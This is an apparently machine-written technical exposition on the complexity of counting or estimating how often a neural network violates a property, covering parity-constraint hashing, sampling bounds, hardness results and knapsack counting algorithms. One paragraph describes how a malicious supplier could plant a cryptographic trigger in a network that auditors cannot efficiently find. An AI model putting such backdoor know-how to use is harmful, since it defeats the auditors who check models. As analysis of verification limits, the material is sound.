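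The assignment (1, 0, 1) therefore comes up with the correct probability, 3/6 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and each of the other five also has probability 1/6. With approximate counts, the probabilities differ slightly from 1/6.

Conversely, one can count solutions with a sampler by fixing one variable at a time. In an example with three variables, about half of many random solutions have x₁ = 1. Among new samples with x₁ = 1, about two thirds have x₂ = 0, and after fixing that too, about half have x₃ = 1. The solution (1, 0, 1) therefore makes up about 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of all solutions, so there are about six.

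The errors accumulate over n bits, so each share has to be accurate to about ε/n. Trevisan's version takes roughly n²/ε² samples for each bit, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.1, that is 90,000 samples per bit for the network with 30 input bits and about 4 billion for one with 6,272. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi add that no known sampler with a strong enough guarantee scaled to formulas with thousands of variables, so they built a counter that uses hashing directly.

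Sampling is useful for verification in its own right. A yes/no verifier returns the first violation it finds, which may be unusual, while a near-uniform sample shows what most violations look like.

The equivalence doesn't extend to the exact versions of these problems. Trevisan notes that an NP oracle is enough to sample satisfying assignments exactly uniformly in randomized polynomial time. It probably isn't enough to count them exactly.

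### The gap between approximate and exact counting

A deterministic algorithm with a level 2 oracle can count violations approximately, so the corresponding yes/no threshold questions lie within level 3 of the polynomial hierarchy. By Toda's theorem, exact counting lies outside every level unless the hierarchy collapses.

If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could replace the level 2 oracle, and approximate counting would take polynomial time without randomness. Exact counting might still be hard.

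Rounding an estimate gives the exact count if the error is below one half, but reaching that precision takes too many copies of the network to be useful. For 2²⁰ violations, ε has to be below 2⁻²¹, which takes about 1.45 million copies. In general, the number of copies grows in proportion to the count, which can be exponential in n.

Some #P-complete problems can be approximated well without the oracle. One is counting the satisfying assignments of an "or" of many "and" clauses. Another is computing the permanent of a 0–1 matrix, for which, as Fortnow points out, Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found an efficient randomized algorithm. In both problems it is easy to decide whether there is anything to count, unlike deciding whether a network has any violations.

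### Parity constraints and ReLU verifiers

Unlike an NP oracle, a real verifier handles only certain kinds of question. Verifiers for ReLU networks usually accept a range for each input and some linear inequalities. A constraint such as "the sum of these 15 input bits is even" can be written as linear inequalities on binary inputs, but each inequality can exclude only one of the settings with an odd sum, so 15 bits take 2¹⁴ = 16,384 inequalities.

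Computing the parity inside the network takes far fewer neurons. If s is a sum of bits between 0 and 16, then |s − 8| has the same parity as s and lies between 0 and 8. Subtracting 4 and then 2, and taking the absolute value each time, gives a number t between 0 and 2 with the same parity, and 1 − |t − 1| is 1 if s is odd and 0 if it is even. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so one constraint on 15 bits takes eight, and the 14 constraints in the example take about 112. A query with parity constraints is therefore still an ordinary verification query in the sense of complexity theory, and Stockmeyer's theorem applies.

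Such a query may still be much harder in practice. Many verifiers compute bounds on each neuron over a whole box of inputs, and split the box if the bounds are too loose. These bounds cannot narrow down a parity until all its bits are fixed, since a parity of 15 bits can still take either value when 14 are known. The constraints also scatter the surviving inputs across the whole input space, so a large region full of violations, which a verifier would normally find quickly, is reduced to isolated points.

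The number of constraints can also be large. If one in a thousand greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels is a violation, reducing the violations to around 64 takes about 6,256 constraints. Each constraint involves about 3,136 bits and adds 24 neurons, so together they add about 150,000 neurons. Hashing therefore requires more computation when violations are common, even though common violations are easy to count by random sampling.

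SAT solvers had similar trouble with parity constraints, and specialized algorithms helped a great deal. Parity constraints are linear equations modulo 2, so a solver can process them with Gaussian elimination. Thornton tested solvers on formulas built from parities, with a 60-second limit. A solver without parity reasoning could solve only small formulas, while one with built-in parity reasoning succeeded.

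Among neural networks, binarized ones are the best-developed case. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* translates the network into clauses and counts with this kind of hashing. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues instead extend a SAT solver to handle clauses, parity constraints and binarized neurons directly, and run ApproxMC on top of it. Their theorem gives the same guarantee as for formulas.

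Shaw and Meel's counter, pact, comes closer to handling ReLU networks because it accepts formulas that mix discrete variables with real or floating-point arithmetic. It counts the settings of the discrete variables for which suitable values of the others exist. Shaw and Meel compared parity constraints with two kinds of hash function based on multiplication, which suit the arithmetic solver better in theory and need fewer constraints. Given an hour per formula, pact finished 456 of 3,119 formulas when it used parity constraints, but only 33 and 40 when it used the other two. They attribute much of this difference to the parity reasoning in pact's internal SAT solver. An earlier tool, which copies the formula to sharpen its estimates, finished 83.

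The estimates were also much more accurate than guaranteed. On 64 formulas with known counts, the average error with parity constraints was 3% and the largest was 26%, although the guarantee allowed 80%. But most of these formulas had only 100 to 500 solutions, so pact needed only a few parity constraints, and the results are weak evidence of its accuracy on formulas that need hundreds. Even with parity constraints, pact failed to finish about 85% of all the formulas in the test set, which already excluded those for which the solver couldn't find a single solution within five seconds.

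## Why can a tiny violation rate not be approximated in polynomial time?

An estimate within a constant factor of the true violation count must be zero when there are no violations and positive when there is even one. Computing it is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a violation exists, so general networks have no FPRAS unless NP = RP. Random sampling is fast when violations are common, but it doesn't remove this difficulty.

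### Telling zero from one

If an FPRAS for violation counts existed, running it with ε = 1 would, with probability at least ¾, return exactly zero for a network without violations and at least ½ for any other network. Repeating this a few times would give a fast randomized algorithm for deciding whether a network has any violations, and therefore for every problem in NP.

*RP* is the class of yes/no problems for which a fast randomized algorithm answers yes at least half the time when the answer is yes, and never when it is no. To avoid wrong yes answers, the algorithm can use its estimates to search for a violation one bit at a time. For the formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), the estimate stays positive after fixing x₁ = 1 and then x₂ = 1, but drops to zero for x₃ = 0, so the algorithm sets x₃ = 1. It then runs the network on (1, 1, 1) and answers yes only if this input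 is a violation. Such an algorithm would put all of NP in RP, and since NP contains RP, the two classes would be equal. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* draws this conclusion for binarized networks and notes that it also applies to Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random sampling.

Most complexity theorists consider NP = RP very unlikely. Many also expect RP to equal P, in which case NP = RP would mean P = NP. On 24 November 2026, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. He explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) that he had lowered it from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it a point after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

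### Planting one certain violation

A simple construction shows that no efficient approximation works for all networks with at least one violation, so the hardness is not limited to the case of zero violations.

Take a network with n input bits, and add k input bits that it ignores and a selector bit s. In the new network, an input is a violation in two cases:

- s = 1 and the n original bits violate the original property, whatever the k unused bits are.
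- s = 0 and all the other bits are 0 as well.

This requires only a small addition to the network. If v is 1 on the original violations and 0 on all other inputs, then ReLU(v + s − 1) + ReLU(1 − s − the sum of all other bits) equals 1 exactly when v and s are both 1 or when every input bit, including s, is 0. With 1 as the forbidden output, a network with N violations becomes one with 1 + 2ᵏN violations. The count is never zero because the all-zero input is always a violation.

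With 20 real bits and 80 unused ones, the new network has 101 input bits. Its violation count is 1 if the original network had no violations, and otherwise at least 1 + 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Even an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, separates these cases, since it is at most 2⁴⁰ in one and larger than 2⁴⁰ in the other. (A computer can try all settings of 20 real bits, about a million, so this particular example isn't hard. The construction matters when n is in the hundreds, and k can grow with n.)

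Choosing k = n² gives a network with m = n² + n + 1 input bits, and the same reasoning shows that approximating the count within a factor of 2^((m − √m − 1)/2) is NP-hard. An algorithm that ignores the network and always returns 2^(m/2) is within a factor of 2^(m/2) of every count from 1 to 2ᵐ. Unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better than this in the worst case.

Even a very loose approximation algorithm could be turned into a good one. Suppose an algorithm could estimate the count for a network with m input bits within a factor of 2^√m. As with the NP-oracle method, one could join n copies of a network with n input bits, run the algorithm on the result, and take the n-th root of the estimate. The joined network has n² input bits, so the estimate would be within a factor of 2^n, and its n-th root would be within a factor of 2 of the original count.

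### Counting can be hard even when finding is easy

The planted violation is artificial, but some natural problems behave the same way. Roth (1993) found in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that approximating the number of satisfying assignments is intractable even for several kinds of formula whose satisfiability can be decided in linear time.

Suppose some pairs of people on a guest list refuse to meet. Each person has a variable that is true if they are invited, and each such pair has a clause "not a or not b". Inviting nobody satisfies every clause, so there is always a solution. But finding the largest possible party is NP-hard, and we could work out its size from an approximate count of the solutions. If we replace each guest with ten twins who get along with each other and share the original guest's enemies, each compatible set of s original guests yields 1,023ˢ guest lists,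 because we can invite any of the 1,023 nonempty groups of twins for each guest.

Suppose there are three guests, a, b and c, and the only pairs that refuse to meet are a and b, and b and c. The largest party has two people, and with the twins there are 1 + 3 × 1,023 + 1,023² = 1,049,599 possible guest lists. If a and c also refuse to meet, the largest party has one person and there are only 3,070 lists. With enough twins, the numbers of lists for two different largest-party sizes differ by more than any fixed factor. A network can check each refusal with one ReLU neuron, so approximating the number of violations is just as hard for networks on which finding one violation is trivial.

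### How many random inputs does an estimate need?

Let p be the violation rate and p̂ the share of violations among N inputs drawn uniformly at random from those that meet the precondition. Write X = 1 for a violation and X = 0 otherwise. For any t > 0, Markov's inequality gives

Pr[p̂ − p ≥ ε] ≤ e^(−tNε) × (the average of e^(t(X − p)))ᴺ.

The average in brackets is at most e^(t²/8), a fact known as Hoeffding's lemma. Choosing t = 4ε makes the right side e^(−2Nε²). Underestimates obey the same bound, so the chance of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives the sample size

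N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the number of runs is ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 after rounding up. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.8 million.

A multiplicative guarantee requires an absolute error of at most εp, and p may be tiny. For p = 10⁻⁶ and a relative error of 10%, Hoeffding's formula gives 184 trillion runs, which is far too pessimistic because the formula doesn't account for how little p̂ varies when p is small. The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/N, so its standard deviation equals εp once N reaches (1 − p)/(ε²p), here about 100 million. Higher confidence multiplies this by a factor that grows like ln(1/δ). Huber (2022), in *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables*, gives a rough requirement of about 2(1 − p)ln(2/δ)/(ε²p), or 740 million runs at 95% confidence.

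This sample size depends on p, the number we are trying to find. Dagum, Karp and colleagues (1995), in *An optimal algorithm for Monte Carlo estimation*, solved this problem by using the results so far to decide when to stop. In the version that Huber describes, we run the network until it has produced k violations, then estimate p as k − 1 divided by the number of runs. For a 10% error and 95% confidence, k is 1,167. If p is one in a million, reaching that many violations takes about 1.2 billion runs.

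Huber's earlier method needs fewer violations. It replaces each run with a random waiting time, so the distribution of the relative error doesn't depend on p, and one can compute the smallest sufficient k exactly. For 10% error and 99% confidence, it stops after 661 violations, compared with 1,676 for the older rule. But both methods run forever on a network without violations, so neither is an FPRAS.

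In practice, the most common outcome may be no violations at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of N runs without a violation is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). This bound falls to 5% when pN = ln 20, or about 3. So after N runs without a violation, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/N. For three million runs, that limit is about one in a million. Such runs can't establish that the rate is zero unless they cover every input.

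| Violation rate p | Runs for an error of one percentage point | Runs for a relative error of 10% | Violation-free runs that rule out rates above p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 18,445 | about 12,000 | about 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18,445 | about 1.2 million | about 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 18,445 | about 1.2 billion | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 18,445 | about 1.2 trillion | about 3 billion |

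All figures are for 95% confidence. Measuring a rate to within 10% takes about 400 times as much computation as showing that it is low, so it makes sense to ask for only an upper bound when that is enough.

### Why cleverer testing doesn't help

Suppose someone picks one of the 2ⁿ inputs at random and makes it the only violation. A tester who can only run the network may choose each input based on earlier results. But every result is "no violation" until the tester hits the violation, so this gives no advantage over fixing the inputs in advance, and q runs find the violation with probability at most q/2ⁿ. For n = 60, a billion runs have about a one in a billion chance of finding it.

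This argument assumes that a run reveals only whether the input is a violation. The outputs of real networks often also suggest how close an input is to one. If the property requires a positive output, an input with output 0.01 is probably closer to a violation than one with output 50. Attacks on neural networks use this very successfully to find violations, but they don't show how many there are, and some networks' outputs give no such information.

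The dependence on ε is also unavoidable for methods based on random runs. N runs produce about Np violations, give or take √(Np). Raising the rate by a factor of 1 + ε would add about εNp violations, which is distinguishable from the noise only if N is at least about 1/(ε²p). Dagum and colleagues proved a precise version, published in full in 2000, using Abraham Wald's theory of tests whose length depends on the results so far. Jones (2017), in *A New Approximation Scheme for Monte Carlo Applications*, states their theorem that, for small rates, every method with a relative-error guarantee needs at least a constant times ln(2/δ)/(ε²p) samples in expectation. The algorithm of Dagum and colleagues needs only a constant factor more.

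If the error is measured as mean-square error instead, the number of runs needed is known, including the constant factor. For small rates, Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) derived upper and lower bounds on this number, and the ratio of the bounds approaches 1 as ε shrinks. Both are close to 1/(ε²p), or about 100 million runs for a rate p of one in a million and a relative error ε of 10%.

### Where the boundary lies

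Sampling can approximate the violation rate in polynomial time if the rate is at least one over some fixed polynomial in the size of the network. For smaller rates, a polynomial-time algorithm would have to use the network's weights, and in the worst case even the weights don't make a polynomial-time approximation possible.

How small the rate must be for approximation to be hard depends on what one assumes. If a network uses n input bits, its violation rate is either zero or at least 2⁻ⁿ, and adding unused bits increases the total, m, without changing the rate. With about n² bits in total, the rate is either zero or at least 2^(−√m), and telling these cases apart in randomized polynomial time would imply NP = RP. For rates like m^(−log₂ m), which is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for m = 1,024, a polynomial-time algorithm would solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(√n). That would contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis, extended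 to randomized algorithms, but might be compatible with P ≠ NP.

Under a stronger assumption, sampling is almost optimal in the worst case, even among algorithms that know the network's weights. The refutation of ETH did not rule out the hypothesis that deciding whether a formula with n variables and clauses of unlimited length is satisfiable takes about 2ⁿ time. If the violation rate is either zero or at least p, about 3/p random runs usually determine which. If the hypothesis also holds for randomized algorithms, no algorithm can do this for all networks in time (1/p)^0.99, up to a polynomial factor in the network's size. For a formula with n variables, p is 2⁻ⁿ, so such an algorithm would decide the formula in roughly 2^(0.99n) time.

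Additive guarantees are also hard to achieve when the allowed error is tiny. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) prove in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* that estimating a count over n variables with an additive error of up to 2^(n/2 − 2) is as hard as exact counting. They add a selector variable x and count the solutions of "if x, then the formula holds". The formula with six solutions among eight assignments then has 6 + 8 = 14 among 16, and two independent copies together have 14² = 196 among 256. With these eight variables the allowed error is 4, so the estimate lies between 192 and 200. Its square root rounds to 14, and subtracting 8 recovers the six.

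Adding unused inputs is easier and gives a stronger result. Five unused bits added to the same formula also give 256 assignments, of which 6 × 32 = 192 are solutions. If an estimate of that count is off by less than 16, dividing it by 32 and rounding still gives the original count of six.

An NP oracle removes the difficulty with small rates. Chakraborty and colleagues add that the number of oracle calls doesn't depend on the number of variables if one only needs to know whether a count is at least c or at most αc, for a fixed α below 1/4.

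### Does the additive estimate need randomness?

Running every network on the same published list of 18,445 test inputs would be deterministic but unreliable, because a developer could build a network that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. Recognizing the listed inputs takes only about one extra neuron per input. A deterministic method has to adapt to the network it is testing, in a way that works for every network.

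The *circuit acceptance probability problem* is to estimate, to within a fixed additive error, the share of inputs on which a given circuit outputs 1. A network with limited-precision weights can be written as a circuit and vice versa, so estimating a violation rate to within such an error is the same problem. *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds* (Tell, 2025) uses an especially simple form of it, which for networks means distinguishing a network with no violations from one that violates the property on more than half of all inputs. Running the network on a hundred random inputs does this with an error probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

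A deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for this task would make randomness unnecessary for every problem that fast randomized algorithms solve with a small chance of error, including *promise problems*, where some inputs may have no required answer. Kabanets, Rackoff and Cook, in *Efficiently approximable real-valued functions*, similarly show that circuit acceptance probability is complete for the class of functions that randomized algorithms can approximate additively in time polynomial in 1/ε.

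Tell gives a reason to suspect that a deterministic algorithm exists. One would exist if some problem solvable in 2^O(n) time needed circuits of size 2^(0.01n) for all large n. Proving that one exists is difficult because it would have major consequences. Tell shows that, for every k, some problem in NP would have no circuits of size nᵏ. Chen and Ren (2020) connect even modest improvements over trying all inputs to lower bounds of this kind, including for circuits whose bottom layer consists of threshold gates, which compute the same functions as threshold neurons.

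The problem does get easier when exceptions are very rare. Suppose a network is known to give the same result, satisfying the property or violating it, on all but at most 1,000 inputs. Running it on any 2,001 different inputs and taking the majority shows which result that is. Tell (2021) surveys *quantified derandomization*, the study of how many exceptions a deterministic method can tolerate before the problem becomes as hard as the general one.

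Even when random sampling is fast, it has a practical drawback for certification, because two auditors who sample independently will usually report slightly different rates. Rounding to whole percentages doesn't fix this, because a rate of 2.5% may come out as 2% or 3%. *Promise Problems Meet Pseudodeterminism* (2021) calls it a central question whether a randomized algorithm can return the same estimate nearly every time. An earlier result by Dixon, Pavan and Vinodchandran implies that if this is possible for circuits, it is possible for every approximation algorithm.

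*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue from 7 October 2026, includes a related AI-generated proof that randomness adds no power to algorithms with logarithmic memory. The result doesn't yet give a deterministic estimate of a network's violation rate, because evaluating a general circuit probably takes more than logarithmic memory.

### Do the weights help on typical networks?

In some networks, a tiny violation rate is obvious from the weights. For example, a threshold neuron that adds up 60 input bits and fires when the sum reaches 60 outputs 1 on only one of its 2⁶⁰ possible inputs. Random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find that input. Most networks could be this easy to analyze even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

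Cryptography provides examples that are also hard on average. A *one-way function* f is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces f(x) for a randomly chosen x, except with negligible probability. One can write f as a circuit, turn the circuit into a ReLU network gate by gate, and forbid the output t = f(x). The violations are then exactly the inputs that f maps to t. With an efficient multiplicative approximation, one could find such an input bit by bit, as in the argument about NP = RP, so f would not be one-way.

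Multiplication is a candidate for such a function. Suppose a network multiplies two whole numbers a and b, the precondition requires a to lie between 2 and some limit M, and the property forbids the output 8,051, which is 83 × 97. For M = 89 there is one violation, a = 83 and b = 97. For M = 82 there is none. An algorithm that can tell zero violations from one can therefore find the factor 83 by binary search over M. For a number with 2,048 bits, about 1,024 runs of the algorithm are enough. The network is an ordinary multiplier, and the hard cases are random products of two large primes rather than specially designed formulas.

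Searching bit by bit requires an approximation that also works on restricted versions of the network, but an argument using a *pseudorandom generator* does not. The generator stretches, say, 128 random bits into 256 bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random ones. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. We can build a network that computes the generator and count an input as a violation if the network outputs a chosen 256-bit string t. If t came from the generator, at least one violation exists, whereas if t is truly random, the probability that any exist is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. An efficient algorithm that could usually tell these two cases apart would therefore distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

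The existence of one-way functions is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and any particular candidate may turn out not to be one-way. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects that some of the algorithms AI systems are now finding will break cryptosystems in current use. If factoring turned out to be easy, the example with 8,051 would no longer support the argument, but the general construction would still work with any remaining one-way function.

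Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network that inverts or evaluates a cryptographic function, but a malicious supplier could build one deliberately. The supplier would choose a secret x and add a circuit that triggers bad behaviour when f maps part of the input to f(x). An auditor with full access to the weights might notice a strange component and reject the network, but couldn't efficiently find the trigger or, in the version with the generator, even determine whether one exists.

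For networks without such components, the evidence is mostly experimental. The tool in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* finished 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each, on binarized networks with at most about 53,000 parameters. Its running time didn't depend on the true count, whereas sampling takes more computation as violations get rarer. Chakraborty and colleagues note similar gaps between worst-case theory and observed speed in other areas, such as SAT solving and linear programming, and call for more research into their causes. Certifying a rare violation rate therefore depends on structure in the network that the counter can exploit, which neither a small parameter count nor access to the weights guarantees.

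## Which networks with binary inputs allow efficient approximate counting?

Some networks have an FPRAS even though counting their violations exactly is #P-complete. A single threshold neuron is the simplest case, but requiring two threshold neurons to fire at once can already rule out an FPRAS, unless NP = RP. The existence question, exact counting and approximate counting compare as follows:

| The violations are the inputs that ... | Deciding | Exact counting | Approximate counting |
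|---|---|---|---|
| keep one threshold neuron from firing | easy | #P-complete | FPRAS |
| make two threshold neurons fire at once | NP-complete | #P-complete | no FPRAS unless NP = RP |
| match at least one rule on a list | easy | #P-complete | FPRAS |
| lead to a "violation" leaf of a decision diagram | easy | easy | not needed |
| meet a list of conditions "if x then y" | easy | #P-complete | unknown |

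"Easy" means polynomial time in the size of the network, list or diagram.

### One threshold neuron

Suppose a threshold neuron fires when 240x₁ + 350x₂ + 370x₃ + 430x₄ is at least 1,001, and the property requires it to fire on every input. The violations are the inputs for which this sum is at most 1,000. Counting them is the same as counting the sets of items that fit in a knapsack of capacity 1,000, where the items weigh 240, 350, 370 and 430. Twelve of the 16 sets fit: the empty set, the four single items, the six pairs and {240, 350, 370}.

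Every threshold neuron can be put into this form. If a weight is negative, replacing its input x by 1 − x makes the weight positive and shifts the threshold. If firing is the forbidden output, replacing every input x by 1 − x turns the "at least" inequality into an "at most" inequality. Neither step changes the number of violations.

Deciding whether a violation exists takes one pass over the signs of the original weights. Setting x to 0 where the weight is positive and to 1 where it is negative gives the smallest possible sum. If this sum reaches the threshold, the neuron always fires.

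Exact counting is #P-complete, and the usual method is a table. Let F(r, s) be the number of sets that use only the first r items and weigh at most s. Each such set either leaves out item r or includes it, so

F(r, s) = F(r − 1, s) + F(r − 1, s − wᵣ),

where wᵣ is the weight of item r. The table needs a column for every s from 0 to the capacity. This is fine for a capacity of 1,000, but weights with 60 binary digits can require more than 10¹⁸ columns. The problem is therefore hard only when the weights are large.

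### Dyer's algorithm

Dyer (2003), in *Approximate Counting by Dynamic Programming*, makes the weights small by rounding them and then corrects for the error. With n items and capacity W, the algorithm has four steps:

1. **Round the weights.** Multiply each weight by n²/W and round down. The new capacity is n². In the example the factor is 16/1,000, so the weights become 3, 5, 5 and 6 and the capacity becomes 16.
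2. **Count the relaxed set.** The table now has only n² + 1 columns. In the example, F(4, 16) = F(3, 16) + F(3, 10) = 8 + 7 = 15.
3. **Sample from the relaxed set.** Go back through the table and choose the items one at a time. Include the heaviest item with probability 7/15. If it is in, include the next one with probability 3/7, and so on. All 15 sets are then equally likely.
4. **Correct the count.** Check each sampled set against the original weights, and multiply 15 by the share that fits. The true share is 12/15, so the estimate approaches 12.

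Rounding down never makes a set heavier, so every set that fits is also in the relaxed set. The three extra sets in the example weigh 1,020, 1,040 and 1,150, but their rounded weights are 14, 14 and 16.

The correction is reliable only if the share of the relaxed set that fits isn't tiny, and Dyer proves that it is always at least 1/(n + 1). Rounding removes less than one unit per item, and a unit corresponds to W/n² of original weight, so every set in the relaxed set weighs less than W + W/n. A set that doesn't fit must contain an item heavier than W/n, because n lighter items would fit together, so removing its heaviest item brings it below W. For example, {240, 350, 430} becomes {240, 350}. Each set that fits can arise only from itself or from a set with one more item, which gives at most n + 1 possibilities. The relaxed set is therefore at most n + 1 times as large as the collection of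 sets that fit.

For 100 binary inputs, a relative error of 10% and 95% confidence, the bound in Vigoda's *Lecture Notes on an FPRAS for #KNAPSACK* (2010) gives about 150,000 samples. This number doesn't depend on the violation rate, because Dyer's algorithm samples from a set that contains every violation but is much smaller than the set of all input vectors. For n inputs and a relative error of ε, the total time is proportional to n³ + n²/ε².

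### Random walks and deterministic tables

Ben Morris and Alistair Sinclair had already found an FPRAS in 1999, using a random walk through the sets that fit. At each step the walk picks a random item. If the item is in the set, the walk removes it, and otherwise it adds the item if there is room. From {240, 350}, for example, it can add 370 but not 430. The walk also stays put half of the time, so that it doesn't alternate between sets of even and odd size. Every move is as likely as its reverse, so after enough steps all sets that fit are almost equally likely.

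The hard part is proving that a polynomial number of steps is enough. Morris and Sinclair used *canonical paths*. They fixed a route of single moves between every two sets and showed that no move lies on too many routes, which rules out bottlenecks. Adding items in a careless order could exceed the capacity partway along a route, so they looked for orders that keep the weight balanced. Their analysis shows that about n^4.5 steps are enough. Fixing one variable at a time then turns near-uniform samples into an approximate count.

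Two groups found deterministic algorithms in 2010. A tiny change in capacity can change the count substantially. If 100 items each weigh 2⁶⁰, raising the capacity from 50 × 2⁶⁰ − 1 to 50 × 2⁶⁰ increases the count by about 17%. Keeping only some columns of the exact table, such as those where s grows by 1% each time, can therefore give inaccurate counts.

Stefankovic, Vempala and Vigoda (2010), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions*, therefore swap the roles of capacity and count. Their table gives the smallest capacity at which the first *i* items have at least *a* solutions. In the example with all four items, this capacity is 960 for 12 solutions and 1,020 for 13, so a knapsack of capacity 1,000 has 12. They compute each row from the previous one by splitting the solutions into those that leave out item *i* and those that include it. Of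 the 12 solutions, eight leave out the item of weight 430 and four include it.

Small relative changes in a are acceptable, because a is the number the algorithm approximates. Successive values of a in the table can therefore differ by a factor of 1 + ε/(n + 1), so the table needs only about n²/ε columns. Each of the n rows multiplies the error by at most this factor, so the final estimate is within a factor of about 1 + ε. The algorithm takes time proportional to n³/ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

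In *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs*, Gopalan, Klivans and Meka (2010) use a layered graph that reads one input bit per layer and tracks the weight so far. An exact graph may need a separate node for every possible weight. They work backwards from the last layer and merge nodes for which nearly the same fraction of the ways to set the remaining bits keep the total within the weight limit. This leaves about n/ε nodes per layer.

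Their method also works when the inputs aren't equally likely, for instance when each bit has its own probability of being 1. It can therefore estimate how often a threshold neuron violates a property in deployment, if the input bits are independent and each bit's probability of being 1 is known.

Both the deterministic and randomized algorithms are now faster. *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* (Jin, Park and Saha, 2026) reduces the deterministic time to about n^2.4/ε^1.4. The randomized algorithm in *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Almost Linear Time* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes time proportional to n + 1/ε^(1+δ) for any fixed δ > 0, which for moderate accuracy is proportional to the time it takes to read the weights. According to that paper's AI statement, the authors designed the overall proof and GPT Astra Ultra supplied the technical details.

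Chen and colleagues first change the distribution of the inputs so that violations are no longer rare. Suppose there are 1,000 input bits, each with weight 1, and the capacity is 100. A uniformly random input has about 500 ones, and the violation rate is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰. If each bit is instead 1 with probability 1/10, about half of random inputs are violations.

In general, item i is included with probability 1/(1 + e^(λwᵢ)), where λ controls how strongly the distribution favours light sets. A set of weight s scores e^(λ(s − W)) if it fits and 0 if it doesn't. The count is a known constant times the average score, which is at least 1/(5n) for a suitable λ.

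Estimating the average by sampling would take on the order of 1/ε² samples. Chen and colleagues instead mostly use Fourier analysis to calculate the probabilities they need, so the lower bounds for methods based on random runs don't apply. For an error of 0.1%, 1/ε² is a million and 1/ε is a thousand, though their 1/ε bound may have a large hidden constant.

### Two threshold neurons

A network can have two threshold neurons with the same weights a₁, ..., aₙ, one that fires when the weighted sum of the inputs is at least b and one that fires when it is at most b. If the property forbids both from firing at once, the violations are the inputs whose weighted sum equals b. Deciding whether one exists is Subset Sum, which is NP-complete. With the weights from the knapsack example, the only violation for b = 800 is the input that selects 370 and 430, and there are none for b = 810. The fastest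 general method for Subset Sum in *OpenAI Math Collection* takes about 2^(0.49n) steps.

This network has no FPRAS unless NP = RP, by the argument about telling zero from one. Dyer shows that this remains true even when a violation is guaranteed to exist. He adds an input z with weight −b and asks for a weighted sum of 0. The all-zero input is always a violation, and any other violation must have z = 1 and solve the original Subset Sum problem. An FPRAS would therefore have to tell one violation from two or more, which is as hard as telling zero from one.

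The number of inputs with sum exactly b is the number with sum at most b minus the number with sum at most b − 1. For b = 800 in the example, this is 11 − 10 = 1. Exact counts for single neurons would therefore solve Subset Sum. But approximate counts of 11 and 10 with an error of 10% can't show that the difference is nonzero, and for larger networks the two counts can be vastly larger than their difference.

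Dyer's algorithm fails here because removing an item helps only with an upper limit on the weight. If the sum must also be at least b, removing an item can break that condition. The relaxed set may then contain exponentially many inputs even when there are no violations.

### Small weights and constraints in the same direction

Small whole-number weights make exact counting easy for any fixed number of neurons. A table records, for each combination of the neurons' partial sums, how many settings of the inputs read so far produce it. With 100 binary inputs, two neurons and weights from −10 to 10, each sum has at most 2,001 possible values, so the table needs about four million entries per input and 400 million in total, which an ordinary computer can handle.

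The same table works for deeper networks and for ReLU neurons, since everything after the first layer depends only on the sums in that layer. The table's size grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the first layer. The networks built from 3-SAT formulas have weights of −1, 0 and 1 but one neuron per clause, so their tables grow exponentially with the number of clauses. The three-neuron networks of Bournez and colleagues are narrow, but the digits of their single input act like binary inputs with weights from 1/4 down to 4⁻ⁿ, and scaling these weights to whole numbers makes some of them very large.

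Approximate counting can be efficient even with large weights if all constraints point in the same direction. Suppose two alarm neurons each add up warning signals with nonnegative weights, and at least one of them should fire. A violation is an input that keeps both sums below their thresholds. Switching off a signal cannot raise either sum, so it never breaks one constraint while repairing the other.

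For m such constraints, Dyer removes up to m items and shows that the relaxed set is at most nᵐ times too large. The algorithm takes time proportional to n^(2m+1) + n^(m+1)/ε². For 100 inputs, the first term is 10¹⁰ with two constraints and 10¹⁴ with three. Gopalan and colleagues also give a deterministic scheme for any fixed number of constraints.

The number of constraints has to be fixed. In the guest-list problem of the previous section, each pair of people who refuse to meet adds the constraint "at most one of these two". These constraints all point in the same direction, but approximate counting is still NP-hard when there can be arbitrarily many of them.

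### Violations given as a list of rules

A verifier may describe the violations as a list of rules, each of which fixes some input bits and leaves the others free, such as "x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0". Each rule describes a box of inputs, and an input is a violation if it matches at least one rule. Such a list is a formula in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), an "or" of "and" clauses.

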